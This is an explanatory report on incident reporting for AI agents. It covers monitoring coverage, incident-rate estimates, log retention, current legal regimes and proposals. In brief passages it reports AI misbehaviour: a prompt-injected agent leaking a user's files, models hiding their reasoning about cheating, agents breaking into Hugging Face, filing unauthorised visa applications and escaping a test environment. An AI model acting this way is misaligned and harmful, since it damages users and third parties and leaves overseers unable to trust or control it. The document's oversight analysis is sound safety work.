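The model is version 3.2 throughout, and the unit is one session. An incident occurs when the agent causes a loss of data or money, or takes an unauthorised action that could have caused such a loss. The flagging rule, unchanged since 1 December 2024, covers every monitored session that scores above 0.7. Auditors take simple random samples and read them in full.

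| | Coding | Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Monitored | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Unmonitored, server not yet connected | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Unmonitored, contract forbids logging | 0 | 50,000 |
| Flagged | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Investigated | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Incidents confirmed | 500 | 700 |
| Other sessions with a blocked attempt | 0 | 300 |
| Audit of monitored sessions with no recorded incident | 1 incident in 4,170 | 2 incidents in 830 |
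| Audit of unmonitored sessions with stored logs | 1 incident in 570 | 15 incidents in 1,430 |

An outsider who knows only that there were 1,200 confirmed incidents in a million sessions can conclude only that the rate is at least 1.2 per 1,000. If she also knows the monitoring coverage for each kind of session, she can reweight the count and estimate a rate of 3.4 per 1,000. The audits add about 360 missed incidents in monitored sessions and 2,800 in unmonitored sessions with logs, for a total of about 4,360 in 950,000 sessions.

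She still doesn't know how often the 50,000 contract sessions went wrong. Unmonitored browsing sessions in the audit had about 10.5 incidents per 1,000. If the contract sessions had between a third and three times that rate, the overall rate is between 4.5 and 5.9 per 1,000, before allowing for sampling error. If the company had left out the reasons, she would probably have applied the audit to all 400,000 unmonitored sessions and reported 4.8 per 1,000, unaware that the auditors had no access to an eighth of them.

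If the flagging rule or the model changes during the year, the company should close the page and start a new one. Otherwise the totals will combine cases from different rules or models, and nobody outside the company will be able to separate them.

### Keep enough records to check the totals

A company fills in this page itself, so someone else needs a way to check it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose keeping three kinds of evidence for investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private files to a stranger. The log shows the instructions the agent read, the documentation shows whether the software around the model was meant to filter them, and the tool records show why the agent could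 open the files. Much of this material is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep and hand over on request.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence but can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Matias and Zhang argue more broadly that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. The risk of misleading reasoning is another reason to keep network and tool records.

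Companies also need to keep logs long enough for someone to discover an incident. Anthropic discovered its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after the model sent it. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the log about six weeks before anyone looked for it. Keeping every log for a year costs more and puts more customers' privacy at risk. A compromise is to keep all flagged sessions and a random 1% of the others. For the invented company, 1% is about 10,000 sessions, enough for both audits. But any given unflagged incident would have a 99% chance of losing its log, so this works better for common failures than for rare, severe ones.

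### What current rules would record

None of the main legal regimes asks for a page like this. The table shows how they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Do near misses count? | Does internal use count? | Number of sessions required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, once the postponed duties apply | A serious incident | No | Generally no | No |
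| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | A serious incident | No | Unsettled | No |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Only certain deception | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Only certain deception | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| White House demand, October 2026 | All AI companies | An incident, with no published threshold | Undecided | Yes | None announced |

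The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that reports to national regulators will be required under Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The postponement doesn't affect a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

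Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that laws in California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A report needs to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

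The White House demand for AI incident reporting followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported the news on 9 October. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the administration called disclosure a national security obligation for all AI companies but did not specify a penalty or means of enforcement.

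The legal force of that demand is doubtful. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary from November 2026, no federal law required AI developers to report safety incidents, and bills on the subject had stalled. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the president's Super Intelligence Force was still considering mandatory reporting a week after the demand, and had 120 days from 4 October, until early February 2027, to make recommendations. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes progress towards national reporting standards on 12 November.

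The state laws might not last either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 forum post, says a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the incident-reporting rules in all three states.

### The Hugging Face case

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, causing limited damage and no injuries. Only the deception category could have made this reportable in California. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI. They also thought the test, which measured hacking ability, was arguably not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest requirement to meet would be showing materially increased catastrophic risk.

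*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that California officials later said the incident did not meet the threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but that doesn't by itself show that the law required it to. The brief also points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

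Arnold and Llerena observe that the threshold is somewhat circular. The duty to report depends on whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased, but a company may need an investigation to find that out. The threshold also further limits which incidents reach analysts, and it is very narrow. If officials treat similar break-ins the same way, dozens could occur in a year and California's records could still be empty.

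### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than harmful incidents. A rise from two harmful incidents one year to four the next could easily be chance, but a rise from 200 near misses to 400 would be hard to explain by chance. The monitor might have improved, however, and to infer that harm has also increased, the analyst has to assume that the ratio of harmful incidents to near misses stays about the same each year.

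Two registers could classify the same event differently if they use different definitions. In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The visa applications look like a control incident under this guidance. Under Wei and Heim's definition, which is based on harm, they were at most a near miss, since the department processed none of them.

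The guidance also excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. Developers who follow it would keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did. This would improve the evidence about each case, but developers can ignore the guidance.

OpenAI adopted a voluntary scheme for disclosing AI misbehavior in September 2026. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the scheme covers incidents from any stage, from development to public use, including those that harmed no one. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that senior safety staff decide which cases to investigate further. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its first six reports were not comprehensive and did not show how often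 misalignment occurs. Adding the number of runs and the share that OpenAI monitored would be a first step towards estimating that frequency.

### Two proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's brief, published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Mandatory reports would include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, and actions would be easier to trace to the agent responsible. The law would specify which data developers must preserve, and a pilot scheme would offer some legal protection to those who report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan and carry out fixes and share what they learned.

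These changes would bring more incidents into the record and make each one more informative. None of the seven specifically includes reporting the number of sessions or the share monitored, which are needed to calculate an incident rate, although a rule on preserving data could cover both.

Matias and Zhang's October 2026 memo responds to the RAISE Act, which defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that such thresholds miss risks from an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* gives another example, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, which escaped its test environment without breaking into anyone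 else's system.

Because developers often can't observe what happens with open-weight models, Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole supply chain. The eight fields would then come from different organisations. A developer can supply the model version, while the business running the agent knows how many sessions there were and which ones it monitored. A tool provider may be the only one to notice the harm. Wei and Heim describe a pesticide reporting network that already works on a similar scale and includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and government agencies. But an AI network would need a shared identifier for each incident, or three reports of one failure could be mistaken for three incidents. Matias and Zhang note that no standards for AI incidents exist yet.

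### Privacy and cost

Some customers pay for a promise that the company will keep no record of their sessions, and the company can complete the minimum report without breaking that promise. It can count those sessions from its billing data and list them in a separate row, as on the sample page. It should merge very small groups, since a row with three sessions might identify a customer. The range for the overall rate will be wider because nobody can audit those sessions.

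A company that already bills for sessions can easily count them, but auditing them takes more work. At ten minutes a session, the invented company's 7,000 reviews would take one person about eight months. That is affordable for a company running a million agent sessions but not for a small business running a few hundred. The small business could send its totals and leave the audits to its supplier. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events, with rapid notice only for the most severe, so that engineers aren't writing reports while trying to stop an attack.

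### Legal risk and candour

The details that make a report useful can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Hoefer's examples are what failed, what the engineers knew and when the company found out. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A company lawyer who heard that might advise writing as little as possible.

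Aviation has an established system that lets pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes the reporter's identity. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations if the person reports within 10 days, but not for crimes, accidents or repeat offenders. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that doesn't regulate the industry, and say that NASA's role helped build trust.

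The evidence comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it may not carry over well to AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides that person among many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about an unreleased frontier model. Voluntary reports also can't show how often incidents happen. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. AI incident reporting may therefore need two channels, a confidential one for near misses and a mandatory one for serious harm and yearly totals.

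Legal protection for developers who report incidents is still mostly a proposal. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. In November 2026, the White House task force urged agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyberattacks, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for the victims of attacks, while Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report. If only victims benefit, a developer whose agent broke into someone else's system would gain no protection by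 reporting it.

### Companies that look harder

A company that monitors thoroughly records more incidents, which can bring it bad publicity. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face greater scrutiny. They also warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. Matias and Zhang say that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose cheaper ways to report and strong standards on conflicts of interest.

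Arnold and Llerena suggest the law could allow companies to report anonymously, with only industry totals published. The regulator would still need to know how much of each kind of session each company monitors. Otherwise, it would be adding up incidents from companies that monitor closely and companies that barely monitor, without accounting for the difference.

Another reply is to compare upper bounds on the incident rate instead of counts. Suppose a competitor has the same million sessions and the same incident rates as the invented company, but monitors only 90,000 coding sessions and 10,000 browsing sessions. It finds 160 incidents and the invented company finds 1,200, so a newspaper that compared the counts would call the competitor far safer. But if unmonitored sessions could have up to three times the incident rate of monitored sessions of the same kind, the upper bounds before any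 audit are 9.9 incidents per 1,000 sessions for the competitor and 7.8 for the invented company, whose bound is lower because it monitored more.

A poor monitor could still undo this. If the competitor's monitor missed half the incidents in every kind of session, it would find only 80, and the competitor's upper bound would fall to 4.9. A regulator that compares companies this way therefore has to require random audits of all of them, including those that have nothing to report.
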